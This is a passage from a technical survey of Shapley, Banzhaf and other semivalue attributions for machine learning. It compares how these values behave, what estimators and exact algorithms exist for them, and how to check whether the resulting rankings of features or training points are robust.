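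Suppose a second model outputs 20 if either $e$ or $g$ is present, plus 8 if $h$ is. For this model the algorithm selects Shapley, which gives 10 to $e$, 10 to $g$ and 8 to $h$. For a model that adds the two outputs, linearity would require $a$ to keep its 52 and $e$ to keep its 10. But $e$ gets 10 only if $t$ averages 1/2, which happens only under Shapley, and Shapley gives $a$ 28. So no candidate gives both features the amounts linearity requires.

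WeightedSHAP values are also harder to compare between inputs, because the weights can differ from one input to the next. If the procedure picks leave-one-out for one loan applicant and Shapley for another, an interaction worth 20 between two features gives each feature 20 for the first applicant and 10 for the second. Income could look twice as important for the first applicant even though the model treated both identically. Averaging WeightedSHAP values over a dataset to rank features combines values on these different scales.

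Choosing the weights once avoids these problems. An analyst can compute each candidate's average recovery error over a separate set of inputs, then use the best candidate for every later explanation. The result is an ordinary semivalue, so it satisfies linearity and its values are comparable across explanations. The improvement over Shapley will be smaller than the published one, but it will be a real estimate of what the weights contribute.

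### Faster computation and other later work

In *FW-Shapley*, Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian (2025) train a neural network to output Beta Shapley values in a single pass. They call these weighted Shapley values, a name that game theorists already use for rules that treat players unequally. The network doesn't learn the weights, which come from eight preset pairs of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The pairs range from (16, 1) to (1, 16) and exclude (1, 1), which gives the Shapley value.

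Computing exact values to train on would take too much computation, so Panda and colleagues use a least-squares fit like the one for the Shapley value, with different weights on the coalitions. They derive it as an approximation for large $n$. For any semivalue, a fit of this kind gives the exact differences between players' values if each coalition of size $k$, from 1 to $n-1$, has weight $p_{k-1} + p_k$. For $\alpha = 1$, their weights are already proportional to these.

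A bigger difficulty is that the fit has to hold the sum of the attributions at some constant, and nobody knows a Beta Shapley total before computing the values. Setting the sum to $v(N) = 61$ for the four-feature model with Beta(1, 4) gives 33, 23, 7 and $-2$, where the true values are 42, 32, 16 and 7. The differences between values are correct, but every value is 9 too low, and a feature that always adds 7 appears to lower the prediction. The order of the signed values from such an estimator is therefore reliable, but their signs and a ranking by absolute value are not.

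Panda and colleagues tested FW-Shapley on three image datasets by revealing pixels in order of importance and measuring the classifier's accuracy. It scored 27% higher on average than FastSHAP, an earlier network that estimates Shapley values, and both took 1.42 seconds per 1,000 images. Changing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also changes which coalitions the network trains on, so the gain may not come from the weights alone.

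For training data, they replaced retraining with a vote among nearest neighbours. Valuing the SVHN house-number data took 1.3 minutes after 30 minutes of training, while a fast Shapley method for nearest-neighbour models took 456 minutes. The two methods found wrong labels about equally well. This is good evidence that their method is fast, but it doesn't suggest that unequal weights improved detection.

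Other recent work makes it easier to try several weightings. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) reconstructs the scores of coalitions when training on each one would take a great deal of compute, and the reconstruction works with any semivalue weights. Changing the weights still changes what the values mean.

One can also keep Shapley's weights and report the noise in the values. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* cites recent work that uses infinite-order U-statistics, which are related to the averages in Kwon and Zou's theorem, to derive confidence intervals for the values of training points. Under any weighting, a point whose interval includes zero is a poor candidate for automatic deletion.

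### Matching the weights to the noise and the task

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) describes the weights as a balance between a player's individual value (what it adds alone) and its complementary value (what it adds to others). The harm from a mislabeled training point is visible in small coalitions, before other data mask it. If a feature is correlated with many others, the information that no other feature provides is visible only in large coalitions.

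If repeated evaluations of the same coalition give different scores, $v$ is noisy. If they don't, the remaining variation comes from which other players are in the coalition, or from errors in estimating a conditional average.

| Main source of noise | Task | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Random training, with few evaluations per point | Ranking training points | Banzhaf |
| Which other points are present | Finding wrong labels, or choosing a small training set | Beta(4, 1) |
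| Which other points are present | Removing points from a full dataset | Shapley |
| Estimated conditional averages of correlated features | Finding a few features that recover the prediction | The best weighting on separate inputs, then fixed |
| None: deterministic model and fixed baseline | Explaining how the model uses its features | Shapley |

Beta(4, 1) is a safer starting choice than Beta(16, 1) because it scored almost as well on average, beat Shapley on every dataset in Kwon and Zou's detection test, and lost less when training was random. Anyone with a few hundred hand-checked labels can choose a weighting better than by using the table if they deliberately flip some labels and see which weighting detects the most flipped ones.

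## Estimating the values from a limited number of model evaluations

Computing a semivalue exactly can take all $2^n$ evaluations of $v$. At a millisecond per evaluation, that is 17 minutes for a model with 20 features and 12 days for one with 30. In data valuation, each evaluation means training a model, so even 20 training points can be too many. One can instead sample some of the coalitions and accept an error. For a few kinds of model, the structure makes it possible to compute exact values without enumerating the coalitions.

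### Using every evaluation for every feature

Plain Monte Carlo sampling estimates each feature's value separately. For feature $i$, it draws a random subset that includes each other feature with probability $1/2$, evaluates $v$ on that subset with and without $i$, and averages the differences over many draws. With $m$ evaluations split evenly among $n$ features, each feature gets only $m/(2n)$ differences, and the method doesn't reuse one feature's evaluations for the others.

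Wang and Jia avoid this waste with their maximum sample reuse (MSR) estimator. It draws each of $m$ coalitions by flipping a coin for every feature, including $i$, and evaluates the model on all of them. The estimate for $i$ is the mean output of the coalitions that contain $i$ minus the mean output of those that don't. In the four-feature model, $10a + 20ab + 24abc + 7d$, averaging over all 16 coalitions gives 29.5 with $a$ and 3.5 without it. The difference, 26, is the Banzhaf value of $a$. Regrouping the same outputs gives the values of $b$, $c$ and $d$.

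Suppose every output lies between 0 and 1, and we want an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Up to constant factors, Wang and Jia prove that these numbers of evaluations are enough:

| Estimator | Largest error in any value below $\varepsilon$ | Euclidean length of the error below $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | $\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$ | $\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$ |
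| MSR | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$ | $\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$ |

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives rough constants. With 30 features and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the first column is about 340,000 evaluations for plain Monte Carlo and 5,700 for MSR. Wang and Jia also prove that any estimator needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ evaluations to control the largest error. MSR exceeds this lower bound by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$, so an estimator that needs fewer evaluations might be possible.

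These are worst-case bounds, and they don't reflect a weakness of MSR. Its two means include the effects of all the other features, which cancel only on average. Feature $d$ adds 7 to every coalition, so plain Monte Carlo gets $d$'s value exactly from a single pair of evaluations, while MSR has to average out the variation that $a$, $b$ and $c$ cause. The table gives the approximate standard error of each estimate, multiplied by $\sqrt m$. Sampling is unnecessary with only 16 coalitions, but the comparison carries over to larger models.

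| Feature | Plain Monte Carlo | MSR |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 51 | 27 |
| $b$ | 51 | 34 |
| $c$ | 29 | 37 |
| $d$ | 0 | 36 |

As a rule of thumb, plain Monte Carlo is more accurate for a feature if the variance of its marginal contributions is less than $2/n$ times the variance of $v$ over all coalitions. This is common when a model is close to additive.

Noise in the outputs shifts the comparison in favor of maximum sample reuse (MSR). If each evaluation has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the error adds $4\sigma^2/m$ to the variance of an MSR estimate and $4n\sigma^2/m$ to that of a plain Monte Carlo estimate. MSR is therefore usually the better choice for neural networks with random training.

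### Which other semivalues allow it

The weighted Banzhaf values also have an efficient estimator of this kind, although Wang and Jia claim that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that does, and that for any other, no distribution over coalitions makes the difference between the two means equal to the value. If every player joins independently with probability $t$, then which other players have joined does not depend on whether $i$ has. The difference between the means is therefore the expected marginal contribution of $i$ when the others join with probability $t$, which is the weighted Banzhaf value. In the four-feature model with $t = 0.8$, the means for $a$ are 46.96 and 5.6, and their difference is the weighted Banzhaf value of 41.36.

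Only the weighted Banzhaf values can be estimated this way. For the means to be correct, the probability of drawing a particular coalition of size $s$ must be proportional to $p_{s-1}$ to weight it correctly for its members, and also to $p_s$ to weight it correctly for the players outside it. The ratio $p_s/p_{s-1}$ must therefore be the same for every $s$, which is true of no other semivalues. So the claim is correct for the Shapley value but too broad as stated. Values of $t$ near 0 or 1 require more evaluations. At $t = 0.05$, only one coalition in 20 contains a given player, and an estimate needs roughly five times as many evaluations as at $t = 1/2$ if the outputs vary equally in both cases.

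Estimators for other semivalues can still reuse every evaluation if they reweight the outputs. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* gives the general formula. Let $D(S)$ be the probability that the sampler draws coalition $S$, and let $s$ be the size of $S$. The estimator multiplies the output $v(S)$ by $p_{s-1}/D(S)$ if $S$ contains $i$ and by $-p_s/D(S)$ if it doesn't, then averages the results over the sample.

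The choice of $D$ matters a great deal. If the sampler flips a fair coin to decide whether to include each of 30 players, a coalition containing only $i$ gets a weight of about 36 million in the estimate of $i$'s Shapley value. If it instead picks a size from 0 to 30 uniformly and then a random coalition of that size, no weight exceeds 31. Thies and colleagues prove that under this second scheme the variance of a Shapley estimate grows only with $\log n$.

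One can also avoid the large weights by grouping the outputs by coalition size. Let $A_{i,s}$ be the mean output of coalitions of size $s$ that contain $i$, and $B_{i,s}$ the mean output of those that don't. Every semivalue is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} c_s \left( A_{i,s+1} - B_{i,s} \right),$$

where $c_s$, the total weight of size $s$, is never more than 1. The differences in brackets estimate the averages $\Delta_s(i)$ and are the same for every rule. An analyst who stores the sampled coalitions and their outputs can therefore switch from Banzhaf to Shapley or Beta(4, 1) without running the model again, provided the sample covers the sizes that matter.

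*One Sample Fits All* similarly estimates intermediate terms from one sample, converts them into any semivalue, and optimises its sampling of coalitions. The estimator has the best known time complexity averaged over all these values, and according to the paper it converges fastest on Beta Shapley values, in theory and in experiments. A second version tunes the sampling to one chosen value and is even faster.

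### Fitting a line to the sampled coalitions

Banzhaf values are the slopes of the best linear fit to $v$, so a regression on a sample of coalitions can estimate them. Kernel SHAP, the best-known regression estimator for Shapley values, uses a similar idea. *Kernel Banzhaf* codes a present feature as $+1/2$ and an absent one as $-1/2$, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw $m/2$ coalitions by fair coin flips.
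2. Add the complement of each one, which contains exactly the features that the first lacks.
3. Evaluate $v$ on all $m$ coalitions.
4. Find the $n$ slopes that minimise the squared error. These are the estimates.

Solving the regression takes on the order of $mn^2$ operations, which is usually little compared with running the model $m$ times.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why Step 2 helps when estimating the Shapley value. Any $v$ is the sum of an odd part, $\frac12[v(S) - v(\bar S)]$, and an even part, $\frac12[v(S) + v(\bar S)]$, where $\bar S$ is the complement of $S$. The Shapley value depends only on the odd part, and sampling in pairs removes the even part from the regression. The same argument applies to the Banzhaf value and to any other semivalue with $p_s = p_{n-1-s}$, such as Beta($k, k$), but not to Beta(4, 1) or leave-one-out,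 which also depend on the even part.

The improvement is large in the four-feature model. After the linear fit, the only odd error left comes from the three-way term, and it is always $+3$ or $-3$. The standard error times $\sqrt m$ is then about 8.5 for every feature. The same regression without pairs gives 38, about as bad as MSR, but adding a column of ones for the constant reduces this to 19. If most of the leftover error is odd, however, a regression without pairs but with a constant is more accurate, because each pair supplies one useful number instead of two.

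The guarantee in *Kernel Banzhaf* says that with on the order of $n\log(n/\delta) + n/(\delta\varepsilon)$ evaluations,

$$\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\tilde\phi$ is the list of estimates, and $\gamma$ is the squared error of the exact fit divided by the squared length of its fitted values. The paper reports a median $\gamma$ of about 100 on its smaller datasets and calls this small. Much of it probably comes from the missing constant. Even the purely additive model $10a + 7d$ has a $\gamma$ of 1.9, because its outputs don't average zero. Pairing cancels the constant completely, so the bound is much more pessimistic than the algorithm deserves.

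The tests used eight datasets, mostly with tree models whose exact Banzhaf values were available. Each estimator used 20 model evaluations per feature. For five of the datasets, the table gives the median relative squared error, $\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2/\|\phi\|^2$, over 50 runs.

| Dataset | Features | Plain Monte Carlo | MSR | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
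| German Credit | 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | below 0.0001 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| TUANDROMD | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

The errors in the MSR column are oddly constant, and all are close to the relative squared error that MSR has for a purely additive model, which is about $(n-1)/m$, or just under 0.05 at this budget. The value functions in these tests must therefore have been nearly additive, which is the best case for a linear regression and for plain Monte Carlo. Kernel Banzhaf's lead should shrink when interactions are stronger. Tests with neural networks on smaller datasets gave similar results to those with trees. Kernel Banzhaf also recovered the order of the top fifth of the features best, especially on the larger datasets.

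*Kernel Banzhaf* also added Gaussian noise to every output. At low noise levels, the paired regression had the lowest error. As the noise grew, its error became similar to that of MSR and the regression without pairs, while plain Monte Carlo did worse throughout. This is expected from the variances, because output noise adds $4\sigma^2/m$ to the variance of both the regression and MSR estimates. Regression removes error caused by the other features, but it can't remove noise in the evaluations. These experiments compare estimators of the same Banzhaf values, so they don't show whether Banzhaf or Shapley is the better attribution.

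The paper extends the regression to other semivalues, but the error bound is then multiplied by a factor that equals 1 for Banzhaf and nearly 5,000 for the Shapley value with 20 players. Early experiments suggested that the estimates are also less accurate.

### Fitting a richer model and correcting it

A linear fit can't represent interactions between features. Regression MSR, the method in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, replaces it with any model $f$ whose attributions are easy to compute exactly, such as boosted trees. The method trains $f$ to predict $v(S)$ from the list of present features, computes the attributions of $f$, and then uses MSR to estimate the attributions of the error $v - f$. By linearity, adding the two gives an estimate of the attributions of $v$.

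Suppose the trees learn $10a + 20ab + 20abc + 7d$, where the coefficient of $abc$ is 20 instead of 24. The Banzhaf value of $a$ in $f$ is 25. The error is $4abc$, in which $a$ has a Banzhaf value of 1, and adding the two values gives the correct 26. MSR now averages outputs that range from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 61, so its sampling error is far smaller.

If the same coalitions are used both to train $f$ and for the correction, the errors of $f$ are smaller on them than on new coalitions, which biases the estimate towards the attributions of $f$. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the sample into parts. For each part, it trains a separate $f$ on all the others and uses the held-out part only for the correction. It then averages the results.

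The experiments covered eight datasets and budgets from 10 to 640 evaluations per feature. For Shapley values, the error was up to 6.5 times lower than that of Kernel SHAP and up to 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, a version of Kernel SHAP with better sampling. For other semivalues, it was up to 390 times lower than that of the best earlier estimator, partly because the earlier estimators were poor. Regression methods for general semivalues had not beaten plain sampling. With small budgets, Kernel SHAP does better because the trees have too little data to learn from.

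Fumagalli and colleagues compared these methods independently of the Banzhaf tests, on Shapley values with roughly 100 evaluations per feature. Their own estimator, OddSHAP, uses boosted trees to find the most important odd interactions, then fits a regression using only those. The table shows mean squared errors for three of their eight datasets.

| Estimator | Cancer (30 features) | NHANES (79) | Crime (101) |
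|---|---|---|---|
| MSR | 0.022 | 0.047 | 36 |
| Random orders | 0.00011 | 0.0035 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000032 | 0.00062 | 0.75 |
| Regression MSR | 0.00030 | 0.00024 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.0000042 | 0.000058 | 0.13 |

Regression MSR beat Leverage SHAP on six of the eight datasets. It also beat the uncorrected trees on all eight, so the correction is worth making for single features. OddSHAP has no published Banzhaf version here, but its central idea should transfer because the Banzhaf value also depends only on the odd part of $v$.

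ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, extends the approach to interactions between features. The Banzhaf interaction of $a$ and $b$ is how much more the two features contribute together than separately, averaged over coalitions. In the four-feature model it is $20 + 24/2 = 32$. ProxySHAP trains boosted trees on the sampled coalitions, computes the trees' interactions exactly, and corrects them with MSR only where that helps.

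The correction often doesn't help for interactions. For groups of $k \ge 2$ features, the bound on the variance of the Shapley correction grows like $n^{k-1}/m$. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for games with fewer than 30 players, or when $m$ is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. For Banzhaf interactions, they found it even less useful as the number of players grew. In one test, they explained how a model matches images to captions, with 60 to 72 image patches and words as players and between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls. The correction made the computation about ten times slower and didn't improve the result.

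Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the earlier interaction estimators, often by several orders of magnitude, and it ran on games with more than 1,000 features. In many of the tabular tests, the explained model was a set of boosted trees, which favours a tree-based approximation. That explains only part of the advantage, because it also held for transformers and graph networks. Tuning the trees' settings reduced the errors substantially but took much more computation.

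### Exact values for tree ensembles

When the model is a set of trees, no sampling is necessary. With a fixed baseline, a coalition reaches a given leaf only if it contains every feature in a set $R$ and none in a set $L$. Other features don't matter. If $k$ features are in $R$ or $L$ and the leaf's output is $w$, the leaf adds $w/2^{k-1}$ to the Banzhaf value of each feature in $R$ and subtracts the same amount for each feature in $L$. A feature's attribution is the sum of these contributions over all leaves and trees.

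One tree with three tests can represent the part $10a + 20ab + 24abc$:

| Coalitions that reach the leaf | Output | Adds to $a$ | Adds to $b$ | Adds to $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With $a$, without $b$ | 10 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| With $a$ and $b$, without $c$ | 30 | 7.5 | 7.5 | −7.5 |
| With $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 54 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Sum | | 26 | 16 | 6 |

The leaf for coalitions without $a$ outputs 0, so it adds nothing. To compute a marginal average, one repeats the calculation with each background row as the baseline and averages the results.

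For the Shapley value, only the factors change. With $r$ features in $R$ and $\ell$ in $L$, a leaf adds $w\,(r-1)!\,\ell!/(r+\ell)!$ for each feature in $R$, which gives $5 + 5 + 18 = 28$ for $a$. Thies and colleagues give such factors for every semivalue and for interactions, and computing each attribution takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

*Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* compares Shapley and Banzhaf values on tree ensembles and gives faster algorithms for both. The Banzhaf algorithms were faster and made much smaller numerical errors, and the two values ranked the features in almost the same order. The leaf formula suggests a reason for the smaller errors, since computers can divide by a power of two without rounding. The similar rankings are plausible for shallow trees, where no interaction can involve more features than the tree has levels. Both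 values take little compute for such models, so the choice between them can depend on whether the attributions must add up to the prediction.

Exact attributions can still be fragile. Zhu and colleagues point out that each attribution is a weighted sum of leaf outputs, and that a leaf's output may rest on very few training cases. If three of the four cases in a leaf belong to the target class, the leaf predicts 0.75, and one more case would change this to 0.6 or 0.8. Zhu and colleagues compute the range each attribution could take if a small number of training cases with unknown labels were added anywhere in the tree. The calculation works for Banzhaf values as well as Shapley values.

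### Exact values for nearest-neighbour classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a test point by a vote among the $k$ closest training points. In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, the players are the training points, and $v(S)$ is 1 if the vote among the $k$ closest members of $S$ is correct and 0 otherwise. When votes have arbitrary weights, computing the Banzhaf values is #P-hard, so an algorithm that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist.

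In a $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier, a training point can change the vote only if the coalition contains fewer than $k$ closer points. The algorithm therefore sorts the points by distance and counts the coalitions in which each point changes the vote, tracking vote totals instead of listing the coalitions. This takes on the order of $nk^2$ steps with equal votes and $Wkn^2$ with weighted votes, where the weights are whole numbers and $W$ is the largest possible total of $k$ of them.

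With one test point and a ten-hour limit, the equal-vote algorithm handled a million training points and the weighted one handled 10,000. Exact Shapley algorithms for the same $v$ didn't finish with 10,000 points, and evaluating every coalition was too slow even with 30. A Shapley method for a softer $v$, the fraction of correct votes, scales better than any of these.

The same paper tests the effect of adding worthless data by placing training points with random labels in a far corner of a two-dimensional dataset. The added points all had Banzhaf values of zero, and the original points kept their Banzhaf values. With Shapley values, the original points lost more than 25% of their total value.

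The coalition sizes explain the difference. Suppose 50 original points are closer to the test point than an added one, and $k = 5$. The added point gets a vote only if fewer than five of the 50 are in the coalition. The chance of that is about two in ten billion under Banzhaf but 5/51, or almost 10%, under Shapley. The result depends on the added points being far away, since a mislabeled point close to the test point can change the vote under either rule. This robustness to added points is also different from the safety margin, which concerns errors in $v$.

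With 5% of the labels flipped, Banzhaf values found substantially fewer of the wrong ones than Shapley values for the softer $v$ did. A wrong label surrounded by correct ones rarely decides a vote, so it barely affects the point's Banzhaf value. But flipping the labels of the lowest-valued points under the stricter $v$ improved the classifier much sooner, because those points did decide votes.

Sampling is an option here too. For 10,000 points with weighted votes, sampling coalitions was 25 times faster than the exact algorithm if errors of about 2% of the largest value were acceptable. Sampling random orders was slower and less stable. Turning random orders into Banzhaf values requires multiplying each marginal contribution by $n\binom{n-1}{s}/2^{n-1}$, where $s$ is the number of earlier points, and averaging over the orders. (The printed formula sums over the orders instead.) With 10,000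 points, this factor reaches 80 in the middle of an order and is close to zero in about 97% of the positions, so most of the marginal contributions barely affect the estimate.

### A working procedure

The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of model.

| Model and value | Method |
|---|---|
| Up to about 20 features, fast model | Evaluate every coalition |
| Tree ensemble, fixed baseline or marginal average | Sum over the leaves |
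| Nearest-neighbour classifier, training points as players | Exact counting |
| Any other model, Banzhaf values | Kernel Banzhaf with pairs |
| Any other model, Beta Shapley or other semivalues | Regression MSR with cross-fitting |
| Strong interactions and at least 100 evaluations per feature | Regression MSR with boosted trees |
| Very noisy outputs, Banzhaf values | MSR or Kernel Banzhaf |

A small pilot helps to set the budget. With about 20 evaluations per feature, one can fit a linear model with a constant and measure on fresh coalitions what share $R^2$ of the variance of $v$ it explains. For Banzhaf values and deterministic outputs, the expected relative squared error is then roughly

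$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{n}{R^2} - 1\right) \text{ for MSR} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{1-R^2}{R^2} \text{ for a regression without pairs.}$$

With 30 features, an $R^2$ of 0.74 and a target error of 10% of the length of $\phi$ (0.01 when squared), MSR needs about 4,000 evaluations and the regression about 1,100. Pairing may lower this further.

Ranking the features can take far more evaluations. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, two features whose true values differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ are ranked in the right order, but closer pairs may not be. In the four-feature model, the Banzhaf values of $c$ and $d$ are 6 and 7. When sampling with replacement, it takes about 600 evaluations with the paired regression, and about 10,000 with MSR, for this gap to be twice its standard error. It often makes more sense to report such a pair as tied.

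To get confidence intervals, the user can split the evaluations into ten independent batches and compute all the attributions in each. The final estimate is the mean over the batches, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.26 times the batches' standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{10}$. To rank two features, the user should compute the interval for the difference between their attributions, because the errors are correlated. Each batch needs new coalitions and, if training is random, new training runs. For regression estimators, each batch also needs several times more evaluations than there are features, or the regression will be unstable. If that requires too many evaluations, the user can instead resample the stored evaluations with replacement, keeping complementary pairs together, and repeat the regression on each resample.

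The user can also check the estimates without extra model evaluations by adding ten imaginary features, which the model never sees, and flipping a coin for each one in every coalition. Their true Banzhaf values are zero, so the spread of their estimates shows how large an estimate can be from sampling error alone. If a real feature's estimate falls within that spread, its sign and rank are unreliable. When coalitions are sampled in pairs with their complements, the imaginary features must be switched in the complement too, just like the real ones.

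Several signs suggest that an estimate has failed:

- The ranking differs between independent batches. Comparing a ranking with the one from slightly fewer samples is a weaker test, because the two share most of their data. Wang and Jia used that comparison when they reported that Banzhaf rankings settle faster than Shapley rankings.
- Adding 100 to every output, including that of the empty coalition, changes the estimates noticeably. The true values don't depend on such a constant, so the estimator needs pairs, a constant term or centred outputs.
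- In Regression MSR, the correction is as large as the attributions of the fitted model. The fit is then too poor to reduce the error much.
- A few coalitions carry most of the total weight.

Very large weights can also go unnoticed. If someone estimates Shapley values for 30 features from fair coin flips, they will almost never sample the coalitions with weights in the millions. Estimates from different batches may then agree closely while all of them miss the small and large coalitions that make up much of the Shapley value. Before trusting narrow intervals, the user should therefore compare the sizes of the sampled coalitions with the sizes the chosen semivalue gives weight to.

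## Checking whether the result depends on the weights or on the value function

A confidence interval for an attribution covers the error from sampling coalitions, but not the effect of the analyst's choice of weights or value function. Other reasonable choices might have ranked the features differently. Anyone who reports or reviews an attribution can check each choice in turn, starting with the weights because changing them usually needs no new model evaluations.

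### Varying the weights

All semivalues average the same numbers, a feature's mean marginal contributions $\Delta_0, \dots, \Delta_{n-1}$ at each coalition size. An analyst can compute these once, combine them with the weights of several rules, and list the pairs of features whose order changes. Subtracting one feature's numbers from another's shows which pairs can change at all. For the four-feature model, $10a + 20ab + 24abc + 7d$, the differences are:

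| Pair | Joins no others | Joins one | Joins two | Joins three | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a - b$ | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | fixed |
| $a - c$ | 10 | 16.67 | 23.33 | 30 | fixed |
| $a - d$ | 3 | 9.67 | 24.33 | 47 | fixed |
| $b - c$ | 0 | 6.67 | 13.33 | 20 | fixed, apart from one tie |
| $b - d$ | −7 | −0.33 | 14.33 | 37 | can change |
| $c - d$ | −7 | −7 | 1 | 17 | can change |

Two features keep their order under every semivalue exactly when one of them leads at every coalition size. The difference between their attributions is an average of the numbers in the pair's row, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so it can't be negative if none of those numbers is. If the row contains both positive and negative numbers, two semivalues can rank the pair in opposite orders, one by putting all its weight on a size where the first feature leads and the other by putting all its weight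 on a size where the second leads.

For rules that come from a distribution of $t$, the test checks whether the two features' curves cross. In the example, $b$ and $d$ cross at $t \approx 0.27$, and $c$ and $d$ cross at the 0.54 already found. These crossing points are worth reporting because they show how far the weights must move to change the order. A pair can fail the test by size and still pass this one. With differences of 2, −0.33, −0.33 and 2, the first feature leads for every $t$, and only unusual rules, such as averaging over coalitions of exactly one other feature, reverse the order.

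A stricter condition is that replacing player $j$ with player $i$ never lowers $v$, whichever other players are present. Player $i$ then can't rank below $j$ under any semivalue. This follows from the safety margin's formula for the difference between two attributions, which Bubboloni and Moretti (2026) also prove in *Comparison games and ranking of players*. It stays true if the analyst rescales the output with any increasing function, since that leaves the sign of every term unchanged. The four fixed pairs in the example all meet the condition.

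When the contributions are estimated by sampling, every entry in the table has its own error, and if the interval for one feature's lead over another includes zero, the order of that pair is undecided. Each random order of the features gives each feature's contribution at only one coalition size, so 3,000 orders of 30 features give only about 100 draws per entry. Coin-flip sampling is worse for this purpose because it rarely draws the smallest and largest coalitions. With 30 features there are 435 pairs, but a reader mainly needs to know about those that affect a decision, such as pairs whose order determines which feature stays in the reported top ten.

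### Changing the performance measure

The second check changes $v$. In data valuation, this can mean changing the performance measure, since accuracy and the F1 score are both defensible for the same classifier. Tamine and colleagues tested this on eight two-class datasets, with 100 training points, 50 test cases and logistic regression. For each performance measure, they estimated the contributions by coalition size once and used the same estimates to compute Shapley, Beta(4, 1) and Banzhaf values.

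Their robustness measure is geometric. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of test cases that the classifier correctly labels positive, and $\gamma$ the fraction that it labels positive at all. Each training point has coordinates $(x, y)$ in a plane, where $x$ is its semivalue when $v$ is $\lambda$ and $y$ is its semivalue when $v$ is $\gamma$. Accuracy equals a constant plus $2\lambda - \gamma$, so by linearity the point's semivalue for accuracy is $2x - y$. Each weighted sum of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ corresponds to a direction in the plane, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. Two points swap ranks when the direction turns past the perpendicular to the line between them.

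$R_p$ is the smallest turn that swaps $p$ pairs, averaged over all starting directions and divided by 45 degrees, the largest possible average. A value of 1 means the ranking is as stable as it can be. With 100 training points there are 4,950 pairs, so $p = 500$ is about a tenth of them. The table gives results for five of the datasets, along with the Kendall rank correlation between the accuracy and F1 rankings.

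| Dataset | Correlation: Shapley | Beta(4, 1) | Banzhaf | $R_{500}$: Shapley | Beta(4, 1) | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Credit | −0.47 | −0.44 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 2dplanes | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

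On Titanic, an average turn of about 3 degrees is enough to reorder a tenth of the pairs under Shapley, while Banzhaf requires 20 degrees. Banzhaf has the highest $R_{500}$ on all eight datasets. On Breast, the three rules nearly tie, with Banzhaf ahead at $p = 500$ but slightly behind at 1,000 and 1,500.

This happens because the Banzhaf points lie almost on a line. If they lay exactly on one, every pair would have the same perpendicular, and no pair would swap order until the direction reached it. Tamine and colleagues trace this alignment to coalition size. On Titanic, a point's contributions to $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ vary together most strongly in middle-sized coalitions, which Banzhaf weights most heavily. On Breast, they vary together at every size, so the choice of weights matters little.

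Two measures can disagree even when the points lie on a line. Suppose that each training point adds three to $\gamma$ for every unit it adds to $\lambda$. The points then lie on a line and $R_p$ is 1. But the accuracy value is $2 - 3 = -1$ per unit of $\lambda$, so accuracy ranks the points in the opposite order to recall, which is proportional to $\lambda$. $R_p$ also averages over directions that nobody would choose, including ones that penalise correct predictions. An analyst deciding between two measures learns more from comparing their rankings directly.

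Direct comparisons of the rankings are less favourable to Banzhaf. On Pol, the Banzhaf rankings under accuracy and F1 agreed with each other less than the Shapley rankings did, even though Banzhaf had the higher $R_{500}$. Banzhaf rankings under accuracy and log-loss, which is not a function of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, agreed better than Shapley rankings on three datasets and worse on five. On the CPU dataset, the correlation between the accuracy and log-loss rankings was −0.53 for Banzhaf and 0.55 for Shapley.

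Sampling error may also have produced some of the near-collinearity. The explanation by coalition size assumes that contributions at different sizes are uncorrelated across training points, and the estimates for Breast and Titanic were nearly uncorrelated. But a point's true average contribution to coalitions of 49 others should be almost the same as its contribution to coalitions of 50, so estimates without that correlation are probably mostly noise. Since all the performance measures used the same random orders, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ share this noise, which can pull the points towards a line. Banzhaf is the most susceptible of the three because about 95% of its weight falls on 20 of the 100 sizes, so it averages over fewer draws.

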